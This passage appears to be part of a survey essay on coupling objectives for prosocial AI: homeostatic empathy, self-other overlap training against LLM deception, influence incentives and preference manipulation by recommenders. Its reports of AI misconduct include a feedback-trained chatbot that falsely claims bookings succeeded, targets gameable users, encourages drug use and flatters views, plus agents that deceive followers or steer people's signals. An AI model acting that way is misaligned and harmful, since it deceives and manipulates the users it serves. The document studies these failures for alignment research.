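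Sanyal (2026), in *Prosociality by Coupling, Not Mere Observation*, reproduced the contrast in an agent that doesn't learn, so every step of its decision can be inspected. The agent predicts how each action would change its internal state and picks the action with the best score. Its distress level is its own energy shortfall plus $\lambda$ times its partner's. Distress then affects the agent's other internal variables, including valence (how good its condition is) and arousal.

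In the one-step game, the possessor starts with an energy of 0.55 and the partner with 0.20. Eating the food leaves them with 0.79 and 0.19, while passing it leaves them with 0.54 and 0.44. By exact calculation, the best action switches from eating to passing at a $\lambda$ of about 0.91. The table breaks down the score for passing minus the score for eating, so positive numbers favour passing.

| Part of the score | $\lambda = 0$ | $\lambda = 0.95$ |
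|---|---|---|
| Valence | −0.500 | −0.100 |
| Arousal | 0.150 | 0.208 |
| Remaining distress | −0.050 | −0.031 |
| Total | −0.400 | 0.077 |

Coupling works mainly by shrinking the valence advantage of eating from 0.5 to 0.1. But arousal favours passing even at a weight of zero, when the partner doesn't count. If Sanyal had left arousal out of the score, the agent would still eat at a weight of 0.95. The threshold of 0.91 therefore depends on both how the designer weighted the agent's internal variables and how much the partner needs the food. The score is also not linear in $\lambda$, since a straight line between the two totals would cross zero at 0.80 instead of 0.91.

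Sanyal also built a corridor with food at one end, the partner at the other and a hazard in between. The uncoupled agent fetched and ate the food, then stayed idle, ending with an energy of 0.745 while the partner fell to 0.02. The coupled agent carried the food across and gave it to the partner at step 9. It ended with 0.605 and the partner with 0.27.

To test whether coupling caused the helping, Sanyal switched off the coupling channel, and the helping stopped in both games. Feeding the channel a wrong value for the partner's energy also stopped it, while a sham intervention that left the channel intact made no difference. The helping therefore depended on accurate information about the partner, and an extra number in the agent's calculations was not enough.

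Coupling didn't guarantee a rescue. Sanyal tried weights of 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1 in the corridor with three levels of metabolic load, which changed how much energy the agents used and how much they got from food. Under low load, the agent helped at all four weights, although its own cost rose sharply at a weight of 1. Under medium and high load, it didn't help at any weight. Even the rescues under low load may have been partial, because Sanyal counts any rise above the partner's starting energy as a rescue, however far below the set point it remains.

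### The same maximiser with a different reward

Both agents' drives depend on the current state of the world, so the coupling term reduces to an ordinary reward, as the match rate does. The agent is still a plain reward maximiser, but its reward depends on its partner's condition as well as its own.

Sanyal argues that the design is not a relabelled social bonus. The partner's shortfall changes the agent's distress before planning starts, the planner scores only the agent's own predicted state, and cutting the channel stops the agent from helping without changing the planner. But the agent's predicted state depends on the partner's energy through known equations, and one could combine these into a single reward that depends on both energies and the agent's other variables. A planner that maximised this reward would choose the same actions.

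The interventions don't distinguish the two designs either, because an agent with an explicit bonus for the partner's welfare would also stop helping if someone set the bonus to zero. Sanyal's distinction is about how the partner's need enters the score. That need passes through the same rules as the agent's own, so the score isn't simply the sum of two welfare terms.

The cart at the fork shows the advantage of this kind of term over one based on commands. Suppose the parcel is a meal, and the person's need is 1 until it arrives and 0 afterwards. With a penalty of $\lambda$ times this need, always going left scores $1-0.5\lambda$, following the signal scores 0.9, and reversing it scores $0.9-\lambda$. Following the signal is best when $\lambda$ is above 0.2, and reversing it is never best.

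If the person points the wrong way three times in ten but the label on the parcel is always right, following the label still scores 0.9, while following the signal drops to $0.9-0.3\lambda$. The match rate and mutual information both favoured following the signal in this situation, whereas a term based on need favours whatever gets the meal to the person.

### From simulated partners to people

All the partners in these experiments were simulated agents. In most tests, the simulator gave the possessor the partner's exact energy level. The partner had one need, which only food could relieve, and relieving it was always good.

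In *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior*, Yoshida and Man (2025) removed the possessor's direct access to the partner's energy. A fixed neural network converted each agent's energy into five numbers, which the agent displayed as a stand-in for facial expression. The possessor trained a decoder to recover its own energy from its own expression, then applied the decoder to the partner's expression. In the five-position world, runs without coupling lasted about 350 steps on average. A partner that starts at its set point and never eats survives for about 333 steps, so these possessors gave little or no help. With coupling, the average was 2,147 steps, and it rose to between 2,625 and 2,812 when the possessor could also observe the partner's expression or decoded state.

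Unexpectedly, coupled runs in this world still lasted between 1,125 and 1,628 steps on average with a random, untrained decoder. Yoshida and Man suspect that this is related to energy being continuous there, since it didn't happen in the food-sharing game. A possessor can evidently keep its partner alive for a long time while reading the partner's state badly, so survival time alone isn't evidence of an accurate reading.

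The decoder works because both agents express their energy levels in exactly the same way. A machine that studied its own expressions would learn nothing about human ones unless it shared human physiology. For the results to apply to people, the designer would need some other reliable measure of a person's condition, and a set point for needs much more complex than a single energy level. Helping would also have to be the easiest way to improve the measurement.

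Another version of the meal delivery shows that it often isn't. A hungry person is waiting down the right corridor, and the cart has four options. The cost column shows the reward that the cart gives up, and the other columns show how much of the person's hunger remains, depending on how the designer measures it.

| What the cart does | Cost | Lack of food | Felt hunger | Visible complaint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
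| Goes left | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Delivers the meal | 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Gives the person a sedative | 0.1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Pressures the person to stop complaining | 0.05 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

If the term measures lack of food, the cart delivers the meal at any weight above 0.2. If it measures felt hunger, the cart sedates the person at any weight above 0.1. If it measures complaints, the cart silences them at any weight above 0.05. A larger weight doesn't make the cart deliver the meal in the last two cases, because delivery lowers the measured hunger no further than sedation or silencing does and takes more away from the rest of the cart's reward.

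The simulated partners had no such loopholes, since the possessor had no action that changed a partner's expression without changing its energy. The way a designer scores death can also create a loophole. If a dead person counts as having no need, a painless killing lowers the term as much as a meal does. In Sanyal's model, a partner with no energy left counts as maximally distressed, so letting it die brings the agent no relief.

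People can also make the measurement inaccurate. If someone goes hungry without showing it, a cart coupled to visible complaints has no incentive to bring the meal. Someone who complains loudly for no reason gets a delivery they didn't need, possibly at the expense of a quieter person. A cart that can choose where to point its microphone can also avoid detecting complaints by pointing it away from the people making them.

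*Social drives 1* (2025), by the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes, describes the same incentives in people. Byrnes proposes that the human brain produces a "sympathy reward", which makes a friend's pleasure feel good and a friend's suffering feel bad. This reward motivates people to relieve suffering, but also to look away from it, or to persuade themselves that the sufferer is an enemy, unimportant or actually fine. It also lets others manipulate them by displaying the right emotions. According to Byrnes, people don't look away more often partly because they enjoy being seen as compassionate and have other social drives. If so, an agent given only the sympathy reward would have the same incentive to look away but lack the other motives that restrain people.

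### Relieving a need and serving a wish

An agent that measures distress perfectly can still act against what someone wants. Suppose a person wants help to finish a marathon that will raise their distress by 0.5. An agent with a coupling weight of 1 would give up as much as 0.5 of its own reward to stop the run. Byrnes gives similar examples from human sympathy, which gives people some motive to slip antidepressants into unhappy people's drinks or to intervene in a struggle that someone finds meaningful. In Byrnes's account, a desire for others' approval usually outweighs that motive, but an agent with only the coupled drive would not have that desire.

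An assistance game would handle the marathon better, because the robot would treat the decision to run as evidence of what the runner values. The robot has less evidence when someone can't express a wish, such as an unconscious patient or a newborn. Coupling to a physical need is more useful in those cases, if instruments can measure the need. For everyone else, the designer could let the person veto the agent's help, but the marathon runner's protection would then come from the veto rather than the coupling.

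At a workshop of the US National Academies, the psychologist Claus Lamm described empathy as feeling another's emotional state while keeping a clear distinction between oneself and the other, and noted that it doesn't automatically motivate people to help. In the simulations, Sanyal's coupled agent likewise never helped under medium or high load, even though feeding the partner was the only way to lower the partner's part of the shared drive.

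### Self-other overlap in language models

For language models, which have no energy level to couple, *Towards Safe and Honest AI Agents with Neural Self-Other Overlap* (Carauleanu, Vaiana and colleagues, 2024) tries to make a model process statements about itself and about others in similar ways. The idea comes from neuroscience, where some research links empathy and altruism to overlap between brain activity for one's own experience and for someone else's.

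Their method uses pairs of prompts. One says that the model plans to steal an object and has to suggest a room to itself, and the other says the same about a burglar named Bob. The prompts go through the network separately, and training reduces the mean squared difference between the activations, which are the numbers that one layer of the network produces while processing each prompt:

$$L = \frac{1}{n}\,\lVert A_{\text{self}} - A_{\text{other}}\rVert^2,$$

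where $n$ is the number of activations. The loss doesn't mention honesty and needs no examples of honest answers.

In the main test's scenario, the model and Bob are in a house with a cheap object in one room and an expensive one in another. Both want to steal the expensive object, but only the model knows where it is, so Bob asks the model. Carauleanu and colleagues counted an answer as deceptive if it sent Bob to the cheap object. They trained each model five times and tested each trained version on 250 variations of the scenario, with objects and rooms that hadn't appeared in training.

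| Model | Deceptive answers before | When told to be honest | After overlap training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, 7 billion parameters | 73.6% | 73.2% | 17.3% |
| Gemma 2, 27 billion | 100% | 100% | 9.4% |
| CalmeRys, 78 billion | 100% | 100% | 2.7% |

The abstract of the workshop version reports a fall from 95.2% to 15.9% for the same Mistral model, so the starting rate probably depends a lot on details of the test. Scores on MT-Bench, a benchmark of general ability, stayed the same for Mistral and fell slightly for the larger models, from 8.81 to 8.40 and from 8.96 to 8.5. The models could also still tell Bob from themselves. When they and Bob had seen the same kind of object in different rooms, Mistral and Gemma always correctly identified where Bob thought it was, and CalmeRys did so 95% of the time.

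Carauleanu and colleagues also wrote two stories that differed more from the training prompts, one about a treasure hunt and one about finding the key to an escape room. Both larger models completely stopped deceiving Bob in the treasure hunt and almost completely stopped in the escape room. Mistral still deceived him in 99.7% of treasure hunts and 59% of escape rooms. The method transferred well in the larger models, but only to stories with the same basic structure.

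In all these stories, Bob wants what the model wants, so the honest answer is always the room the model would choose for itself. A model that had only learned to name the room with the most desirable object would therefore get a perfect score. The stories could separate this from honesty by having Bob ask for the plastic fork while the model wants the espresso machine. A model that confused Bob's aims with its own would then send him to the wrong room.

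One of the published answers adds to this doubt. After training, Mistral correctly pointed Bob to the dining room, where the espresso machine was, but said the fork in the bedroom was "a decoy to mislead others", although the story contains no decoy. The test scored this answer as honest because it checked only which room Mistral named.

The evidence that overlap caused the improvement is also mixed. In one type of layer in Gemma, the average difference between the two kinds of activation was 0.527 both before and after training, although deception had fallen by more than 90 percentage points. Carauleanu and colleagues then measured the attention layers and found a decrease from 11 to 7.67. They compared their method only with a prompt asking for honesty, so it is unclear whether ordinary training on a few honest answers would have worked as well. The test prompts also gave the model a reason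 to deceive. They acknowledge that their stories are simple and propose testing models that conceal their aims over long periods.

### Overlap and indifference

Carauleanu and colleagues tried a similar loss on a small simulated agent that knew which of two landmarks was the goal and which was a trap. A second agent, which couldn't tell them apart, followed the first, and the first earned a reward for luring it into the trap. The loss compared the first agent's activations when the follower was out of sight with its activations when the follower seemed to be nearby. It also penalised large departures from the agent's original movements. After training, the agent behaved much more like one that had never had an incentive to deceive, although the reward for deception was still in place.

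In this experiment, the loss penalises any internal reaction to the follower's presence. Overlap can reduce deception here simply because deceiving someone requires reacting to them. An agent with complete overlap would move exactly the same way whether or not anyone was following, so it couldn't trap or rescue a follower. Homeostatic coupling has the opposite effect, because it makes the agent's behaviour depend on its partner's condition.

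Self-other overlap also differs from the other coupling terms because its loss depends on the network's activations. Two networks can choose the same actions in every situation with very different activations, and this loss would score them differently, which no reward on states and actions can do. This could be an advantage with a model that behaves well only because it expects a test. Carauleanu and colleagues could tell their deceptive agents from their honest ones by average overlap with 94% to 100% accuracy, although both had learned in the same simple environment.

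The overlap might not last if the model kept learning. In *Against empathy-by-default*, Byrnes argues that similar internal representations don't by themselves provide a motive to help. Someone who likes tofu may expect to like feta because it looks similar, but the expectation disappears with the first bite. Similarly, an agent that values its own meals might at first value a partner's meals too. If the partner's meals bring the agent no reward, it learns to stop valuing them.

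For example, suppose the agent predicts a reward of 10 from its own meal and, by association, 2 from its partner's. If the second prediction drops by 10% each time the partner eats and the agent gets no reward, it falls to 0.7 after 10 meals and 0.24 after 20. Defenders of the overlap approach reply that people stay empathetic despite this pressure, so stronger incentives may preserve the overlap. Byrnes accepts that the brain may have a mechanism for this but says the approach's defenders need to identify it.

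Carauleanu and colleagues kept training their simulated agent on the overlap loss alongside the deceptive reward. Their experiments show that, while applied, the loss can outweigh that reward, but not what would happen if training continued on the reward alone. Homeostatic coupling avoids this particular problem because the partner's relief is part of the reward, so further learning reinforces the agent's interest in the partner for as long as the designer keeps the term.

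## When the agent can change the human

So far, the person at the fork has signalled left or right with fixed odds, whatever the cart did. But an agent rewarded for correlation with human behaviour can raise its score by changing that behaviour. This already happened with the typist who gave up and pressed the same key every time, and with the hungry person whom the cart pressured to stop complaining.

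Suppose the cart follows the signal and can also set, at no cost, the probability $p$ that the person signals left. With a mutual-information term of weight $\lambda$, it maximises

$$0.8 + 0.2p + \lambda\,h(p),$$

where $h(p)$ is the entropy of the signal. The slope is zero when

$$\frac{p}{1-p} = 2^{0.2/\lambda}.$$

| Weight $\lambda$ | Left signals after steering | Mutual information | Total with steering | Best total with a fixed person |
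|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 94% | 0.32 bits | 1.004 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 80% | 0.72 bits | 1.032 | 1 |
| 0.2 | 67% | 0.92 bits | 1.117 | 1.1 |
| 1 | 53% | 1.00 bits | 1.903 | 1.9 |

At a weight of 0.2, the cart steers the person to signal left two-thirds of the time. The entropy term keeps it from going further, because a person who always gives the same signal conveys no information. At every positive weight, a cart that can steer the person does better by following the signals than by always going left, whereas with a fixed person it ignored all signals at weights below 0.1. At a weight of 0.05, the designer would see the cart follow every signal and might not notice that it had taught the person to signal left 16 times out of 17.

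With a match-rate term the total is $0.8+0.2p+\lambda$, which keeps rising until $p$ is 1. This objective doesn't reward keeping the person's signals varied, so the cart ends up going left every time with a perfect match rate, as it would with no added term. If the signals have changed but the person still wants half of the parcels delivered to the right, half of the deliveries go to the wrong place.

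The plain maximiser that always picks left earns 1 at any value of $p$, so it gains nothing by influencing the person. With the match-rate term, each right signal that the cart turns into a left one raises its objective by $\lambda$ or 0.2, whichever is smaller. If changing a signal carries a penalty of more than 0.2, the cart leaves the person alone at any weight $\lambda$.

Mutual information has a further weakness here, because it doesn't show who influenced whom. Suppose the cart tosses a coin, announces which way it will go, and the person then points that way. The person's signal and the cart's choice share 1 bit of information, just as they do when the cart obeys the person. Transfer entropy, which Jiang and colleagues used in the corridor, would distinguish the two cases because it counts only influence from the person to the cart.

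The other coupling terms respond differently to steering. Empowerment depends on what the person could signal, so it falls to zero if the cart blocks the right signal but stays at 1 bit if the cart persuades the person never to use it. A KL penalty for departing from human behaviour also leaves the cart with an incentive to persuade, since a left signal is worth about 0.18 more to it than a right one when people follow the signal 95% of the time and $\beta$ is 0.2. But if steering is itself one of the cart's actions, the penalty applies to steering too, and rules it out if people in the cart's place would never do it.

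### When the human supplies the reward

A plain reward maximiser has a reason to steer the person when its reward comes from them. For example, the person might give the cart 1 point for going where they pointed, while taking the right corridor loses it 0.2 points for battery use. Following the signals then earns an average of 0.9 if left and right are equally likely, and 1 if the person always signals left, so the cart benefits from getting them to signal left. This is the match-rate objective again, but the designer has added no coupling term and may not realise that the reward contains one.

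Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, model such cases by adding a variable $\theta_t$ to the environment. It stands for everything about the person that affects how they evaluate events, including their preferences, beliefs and emotions, and the agent's actions can change it. An agent that collects the person's evaluation at each moment maximises

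$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t R_{\theta_t}(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1})\Big].$$

In their example, a recommender can show Bob conspiracy theories. The first one earns −100, because Bob dislikes it, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist who rates each later one at +100. The recommender breaks even after two steps, so over any longer horizon its best policy is to convert Bob and keep him converted. The original Bob would want it never to show him conspiracy theories, even if he came to believe them, whereas the converted Bob would want it to always show them.

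A shorter planning horizon would stop this recommender, but it doesn't work in general. A recommender that considers only the next click chooses clickbait, which gets clicks immediately but loses the user's trust later. One that looks further ahead avoids it. Carroll and colleagues also prove that, in a class of simple environments with two possible states of mind, a long enough horizon always makes influence optimal if the changed person would give a higher average reward than the original one. A designer who picks the horizon therefore chooses between kinds of influence, and may not find a horizon that avoids them all.

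### Tracing the incentive in a diagram

Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, offer a way to find such motives before training anything. A causal influence diagram is a graph in which arrows show what affects what. One node is the agent's decision, one or more are its utility (the reward it maximises), and the rest are other features of the world. The agent has an instrumental control incentive on a feature $X$ if, for every optimal policy,

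$$\mathbb{E}\big[\,\mathcal{U}_{X_d}\big] \neq \mathbb{E}\big[\,\mathcal{U}\,\big],$$

given what the agent observes. On the right is the utility it actually gets. On the left, $X$ alone takes the value it would have had under some other decision $d$, while everything else stays the same. For the cart with a mutual-information weight of 0.2, let $X$ be the odds of a left signal. It scores 1.117 with the odds it has set and 1.1 with the odds it would have found, so it has an incentive to control them. The plain maximiser scores 1 either way.

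Everitt and colleagues prove that a diagram permits a control incentive on $X$ exactly when a chain of arrows leads from the decision through $X$ to the utility. When a system recommends posts, they affect the user's opinions, which in turn affect clicks, so the system may have an incentive to change those opinions. It might, for example, favour posts that stir up strong emotions if emotional users click more predictably. The user's original opinions also affect clicks, but the system can't change them, so it has no control incentive on them.

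The same test applies to the objectives compared so far.

| What the agent maximises | What its score depends on in the person | What it has reason to do to them |
|---|---|---|
| Battery reward only | Nothing | Nothing |
| The person's ratings | Their opinion of the service | Serve them well, or win them over |
| Match rate or mutual information | Their signals | Make the signals more rewarding to follow |
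| KL penalty with a fixed human policy | Their signals | The same, unless the penalty covers steering |
| Human empowerment | What they can bring about | Widen their influence, wanted or not |
| The person's need | Their measured condition | Relieve the need, or lower the measurement |
| Assistance game | Their actions and their fixed preferences | Guide their actions |

The graph can't distinguish good influence from bad. Bringing a meal and giving a sedative both affect the score through the person's hunger, so removing that path would also remove the agent's reason to feed them. In the assistance game, the agent has no incentive to change the person's preferences, but only because the game defines them as fixed.

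The theorem also doesn't measure how strong an incentive is, and applying it requires the designer to know the causal relations. Everitt and colleagues consider this manageable, since many of them follow from the designer's own choices. In their redesign, the recommender is rewarded for the clicks that a separate model predicts from the user's original preferences. Changing the user's opinions then doesn't increase the reward, but choosing posts the user would like still does. Because the predictions have to describe the original user, they suggest training the model on how many clicks each post would get if the user saw it alone.

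### Whether recommenders make people predictable

The best-known claim that this already happens comes from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who writes in *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* that content-selection algorithms that maximise clicks will learn to manipulate people into clicking more predictably, and that this may contribute to polarisation. In support, he cites a 2019 *Wired* article he co-wrote, whose title calls for algorithms to undergo trials like those for drugs. The diagram shows that the incentive can exist, but not that deployed recommenders have learned to act on it.

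*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) demonstrated the effect with simulated users. Each user's taste was a direction on a circle, and users gradually adopted tastes that the available content would satisfy better. Users whose tastes lay in two regions of the circle chose less randomly, so a recommender could get more engagement from them. A recommender trained by reinforcement learning for long-term engagement moved almost all users' tastes into one narrow region. A recommender that considered only the next choice did the same to a lesser degree.

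They then added two terms to the reward. One scores each item by the user's initial tastes, and the other by the tastes the user would have developed if shown randomly chosen content. They call the changes in taste under random content natural preference shifts. Both are coupling terms based on tastes the recommender can't change, because the user either held them before it acted or would have developed them without it. The scores below are totals over a run.

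| Recommender | Engagement | Value by initial tastes | Value by natural tastes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next choice only | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-term | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Next choice only, with added terms | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 |
| Long-term, with added terms | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The long-term recommender lost 30% of its engagement but served its users' earlier tastes far better. This improvement is partly to be expected, because the training reward included the two measures on the right. A harder test trained the recommender against a model of the users' dynamics, learned from 7,500 recorded runs of ten steps each. With the real simulated users, the resulting recommender scored 5.61 and 4.43 on the two measures, nearly as well as one trained on those users directly. But the learned model overestimated how well the unpenalised recommender served users' initial tastes, giving a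 value of 1.28 when the correct figure was −0.08.

Carroll and colleagues chose a simulation in which manipulation would be rewarded, and wrote that the extent of manipulative influence in practice "has yet to be measured". Measuring it is difficult because a recommender's predictions can improve for several reasons. *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* (2022) points out that the system may have learned what its users like, the users may have changed on their own, or the system may have changed them. *An Offer you Cannot Refuse?* (2023) uses commercial data to study whether Amazon's book recommender made it harder over time for users to change their preferences. Even a clear trend would not show that the recommender caused it, because readers' habits and the range of books changed in the same years. Russell's claim is therefore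 sound as an argument about incentives and well supported in simulation, but the evidence that it describes existing platforms is much weaker.

### Language models trained on user feedback

A chatbot has more ways to affect its users than a recommender does, since it can write anything. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small, safety-trained model, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from other language models playing the users. They alternated between collecting conversations with the latest model and adjusting it towards the responses that got good ratings.

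Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. When users talked about a temptation such as drug use and liked answers that supported it, the model learned to encourage them. When users asked about politics, it learned to agree with their views, even extreme ones. In another setting, the model tried to book a trip with a tool that always failed, and users couldn't see the error. It learned to claim that the booking had succeeded, to suggest that the trip was a bad idea, or to carry on as if it hadn't tried to book yet, for example by asking for more details. All three responses avoided the bad rating that users tended to give when the model mentioned the error.

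Most people wouldn't reward a chatbot for encouraging drug use, so Williams and colleagues made only a fraction of the simulated users gameable, meaning that harmful answers could win their approval. Even when only 2% were gameable, the model learned to identify them from their descriptions and treated the other users properly. Making gameable users rare gives little protection because the model can target them. If a harmful answer gains one point from a gameable user and loses one from anyone else, giving it to everyone loses an average of 0.96 points per user. Giving it only to the gameable 2% gains an average of 0.02, with no losses to offset it.

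Williams and colleagues tried to prevent this by mixing in ordinary safety training, which hardly reduced the harm even when it made up 75% of the data. They also used another model to remove harmful conversations before training. This often helped, but in the booking task the trained model stopped lying and instead tried more subtly to talk the user out of the trip. Standard tests for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and toxicity often showed no change, and when 2% of users were gameable, the trained model scored the same as the original. When the model wrote out its reasoning, it usually justified the harmful answer as good for the user.

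The experiment shows that a simple training method can produce a model that finds and exploits susceptible users if their ratings reward this. It doesn't show how many real users would give such ratings, because it included no real users. Williams and colleagues also say that the setting in which users take up harmful habits and then enjoy them is unrealistic. They cite Wen and others (2024), who found that training on ratings from human annotators can teach a model to mislead those annotators about whether its answers are correct. Annotators are harder to target than users because the model usually has no information about who will rate it.

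Later work has mostly studied sycophancy, in which a model's answers often match the user's beliefs. At first, the match comes only from the model changing its answers. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) collects findings from several studies. In one, models from seven families agreed with wrong beliefs 63.7% of the time on average (range 46.6% to 95.1%) when a user simply stated an opinion. In another, models changed a correct answer to a wrong one in 14.7% of cases after the user disagreed. Users also rated sycophantic answers as better and were more willing to use them again, so training on such ratings rewards agreement. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) reports that researchers have shown formally how optimising a learned reward can amplify a bias in the preference data.

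*Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) reports that training models to be warmer also makes them more sycophantic, so ratings are not the only cause of sycophancy.

The user can change as well. *Position* (2026), which argues for models that serve users' long-term well-being, cites press reports of people whose beliefs became increasingly detached from reality during long conversations with an assistant. Some had voiced fear or doubt, but the assistant kept affirming their interpretation until they treated its support as evidence. The paper also notes that OpenAI withdrew updates that had made its models too flattering. These cases fit the incentive that Williams and colleagues studied, but they don't establish that the models had learned to change anyone, because an assistant that has learned only to agree could reinforce a delusion as a side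 effect.

### Rewarding influence outright

Some objectives directly reward an agent for changing what others do. The main example is the influence reward of Jaques and colleagues, which had good results among artificial agents. They tested it in two games in which apples give reward and each agent gains in the short run by acting selfishly. In Harvest, the agents share a limited supply of apples. In Cleanup, apples grow only if an agent cleans a river, which brings no direct reward.

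In the first experiment, only some of the agents received the influence reward, and the others could see those agents' actions. Groups with influencers collected more apples in total than ordinary groups and more than groups whose agents could see one another's actions but got no influence reward. One influencer in Cleanup had learned to move only when going after an apple. The others could tell from its movements whether there were apples outside their view, so it influenced where they went.

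The second experiment gave the agents a channel for sending symbols. Jaques and colleagues argue that influence through this channel should be helpful, because the listener earns only the game's reward and can ignore any symbol that doesn't help it get more. Influence was rare, exceeding its average in fewer than 10% of steps. Across 100 training runs with different settings, agents that were influenced more also earned more, with a correlation of 0.67 in Cleanup and 0.34 in Harvest. Some of this correlation may arise because runs in which learning went well produced both good listeners and high rewards.

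In the third experiment, each agent learned its own model of the others and used it to estimate how they would have acted if it had acted differently, so it no longer needed access to their networks. The agents again did better than those without the influence reward, and exceeded the previous best results on both games. They received the reward only when the other agent was in view, because the estimates were more accurate then. Jaques and colleagues acknowledge that this could encourage agents to stay close together. Guckelsberger and others (2018) had similarly found that a video-game opponent rewarded for influencing the player's next state mostly stayed near the player.

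The argument about free listeners holds only if they find out when a message has misled them. Jaques and colleagues note that their agents met repeatedly, so a liar would have lost its influence, and that this might not hold in a single encounter. The simulated travellers in the booking task lacked this protection because they rated the chatbot before they could discover that it had lied. Jaques and colleagues also accept that agents can use actions to influence one another in uncooperative ways. Blocking someone's path, for example, changes what they do next. When an agent deals with people, an influence reward therefore rewards the behaviour that the other objectives produce by accident. Its good results come from listeners who could check what they heard against their own reward.

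### Taking away the incentive to influence

The opposite remedy lets the agent affect the person but gives it no credit for doing so. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, call a part of the world delicate if it is hard to write a reward for and easy to damage on purpose. A person's political beliefs are an example. Write $Z$ for the delicate part, $a$ for the action under consideration and $\bar a$ for a default action. The agent scores $a$ by

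$$\mathcal{U}_{\pi,\,a,\,Z_{\bar a}},$$

the reward it would get by taking $a$ and following its policy $\pi$ afterwards if $Z$ developed as it would have under the default. This cuts every chain from the action through $Z$ to the reward, so there is no control incentive on $Z$.

For the cart, $Z$ is the probability that the person signals left, and the default is to leave it at one half. Following the signal then scores $0.9+\lambda$ with either the match rate or mutual information, whatever the cart does to that probability. The cart gains nothing by steering the person, and it stops doing so if steering carries even a small penalty. The thresholds for obedience return to the values they had when the cart could not change the person.

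Farquhar and colleagues illustrate the method with an agent that is rewarded for reaching an ice cream before it melts. A long path earns a reward of 1. A short path would earn 10, but a person is blocking it, and the agent can push them into a river. An ordinary agent pushes the person and takes the short path. An agent with the path-specific objective evaluates the short path as if the person were still on it, so it takes the long one.

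If the person is in the river for some other reason, the same agent takes the short path. Farquhar and colleagues consider this an advantage because the agent adapts to events it didn't try to cause. In a version where it acts at random 10% of the time, it sometimes pushes the person in by accident and then takes the short path. Its average score is 0.9 after a penalty of 11 for each push, which the agent never observes. The objective removes the incentive to push people in, but the agent has no reason to pull anyone out because the objective doesn't account for their welfare.

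They also tested a simulated recommender with ten types of user and ten types of article. They treated the users' interests as delicate but not their loyalty to the service, because they considered it acceptable for a recommender to earn loyalty by being good. Over 100 runs, the path-specific objective slowed the drift in interests without a meaningful loss of accuracy or any noticeable effect on loyalty, and it added less than 15% to the training time. Three ways of estimating the undisturbed interests worked about equally well, including freezing them at their starting values.

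The drift continued, however, because these users became more interested in whatever they saw. Even a recommender that chose at random changed them, and an accurate one changed them faster because it kept showing them the same topics. Removing an agent's incentive to influence something delicate makes the agent safe only if that thing is stable, which for Farquhar and colleagues means that actions not aimed at it seldom harm it. They can show that a system is unstable by finding a counterexample, but have no way to prove that one is stable. They suggest that political views may be fairly stable, since people already live among many competing influences, but point out that this fails if the material that interests someone most is also what would radicalise them.

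The designer also faces the practical difficulty of deciding what is delicate, observing it, and estimating how it would have developed otherwise. For effects that unfold over several steps, that development cannot be estimated from experiments alone, though it can be with a simulation. With people, the estimate depends on a model of how their minds would have changed without the agent.

### When help means changing someone's mind

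This remedy can also remove the incentive for useful influence, such as teaching. A tutor's lessons affect exam results only by changing what the student knows, so if the student's mind is treated as delicate, the tutor isn't rewarded for teaching. The designer can exempt knowledge and protect only opinions, but a good history lesson changes both.

The cart can face the same problem. Suppose it must obey the person's final signal, the person points the wrong way three times in ten, and the label on the parcel is always right. Showing the person the label would raise correct deliveries from 70% to 100%. But a path-specific objective that holds the person's signals at what they would have been without the label gives a score of 70% whether or not the cart shows it, so the cart has no reason to show it.

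Carroll and colleagues looked for an objective that would allow good influence and prevent bad influence. They compared eight objectives, which differ in whose evaluation counts when a person's preferences change.

| Whose evaluation counts | Main weakness |
|---|---|
| The person at each moment | Rewards making them easier to satisfy |
| The person at the end | Ignores every earlier objection to the influence |
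| The person at the start | Can lock in preferences they would have outgrown |
| The person as they would have become without the agent | Gives no credit for helping them improve on that |
| The person at each moment, with all influence forbidden | Often permits only inaction |
| The person now, looking one step ahead | Still allows clickbait, and limits what the agent can do |
| One version that the designer considers correct | The designer has to choose it |
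| Every version the person could become, none of whom may do worse than under inaction | Often permits only inaction |

They class ordinary RLHF as close to the second, because annotators judge an answer after reading it, when it may already have persuaded or flattered them. The third can still lead to influence, even though the agent gains nothing by changing an evaluation that has already happened. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, though he isn't pursuing it. An assistant that serves this initial wish pushes him into poetry. He hates the life and would rate each further step at −10, but the assistant keeps him there because it counts only his initial wish.

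The last objective is Carroll and colleagues' own proposal. An agent may influence the person only if every possible version of them would consider the result at least as good as having no agent. Among the policies that pass, it should choose one that no alternative improves on for all versions. This allows a tutor to teach if the student would approve both before and after, and it rules out converting Bob. But it gives a veto to every version of a person, including those that only manipulation could produce, and in Bob's case the only policy that passes is inaction. A therapist would have trouble meeting this standard with a patient who is attached to a harmful belief, even though that attachment is often why the patient needs therapy.

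One response is to ask people how they want to change. *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* holds that solutions depend on such wishes, which are preferences about one's own preferences. Carroll and colleagues' paper opens with a case that tests this idea. Alice, who has health problems, tells her assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food, but later tells it to forget that and order fast food. Holding her to the first instruction, which was a meta-preference, would protect her from a passing temptation, but she may have thought it over and changed her mind, and then the assistant would be enforcing a wish she no longer has. An assistant rewarded according to her latest meta-preference would instead have a reason to influence that preference too.
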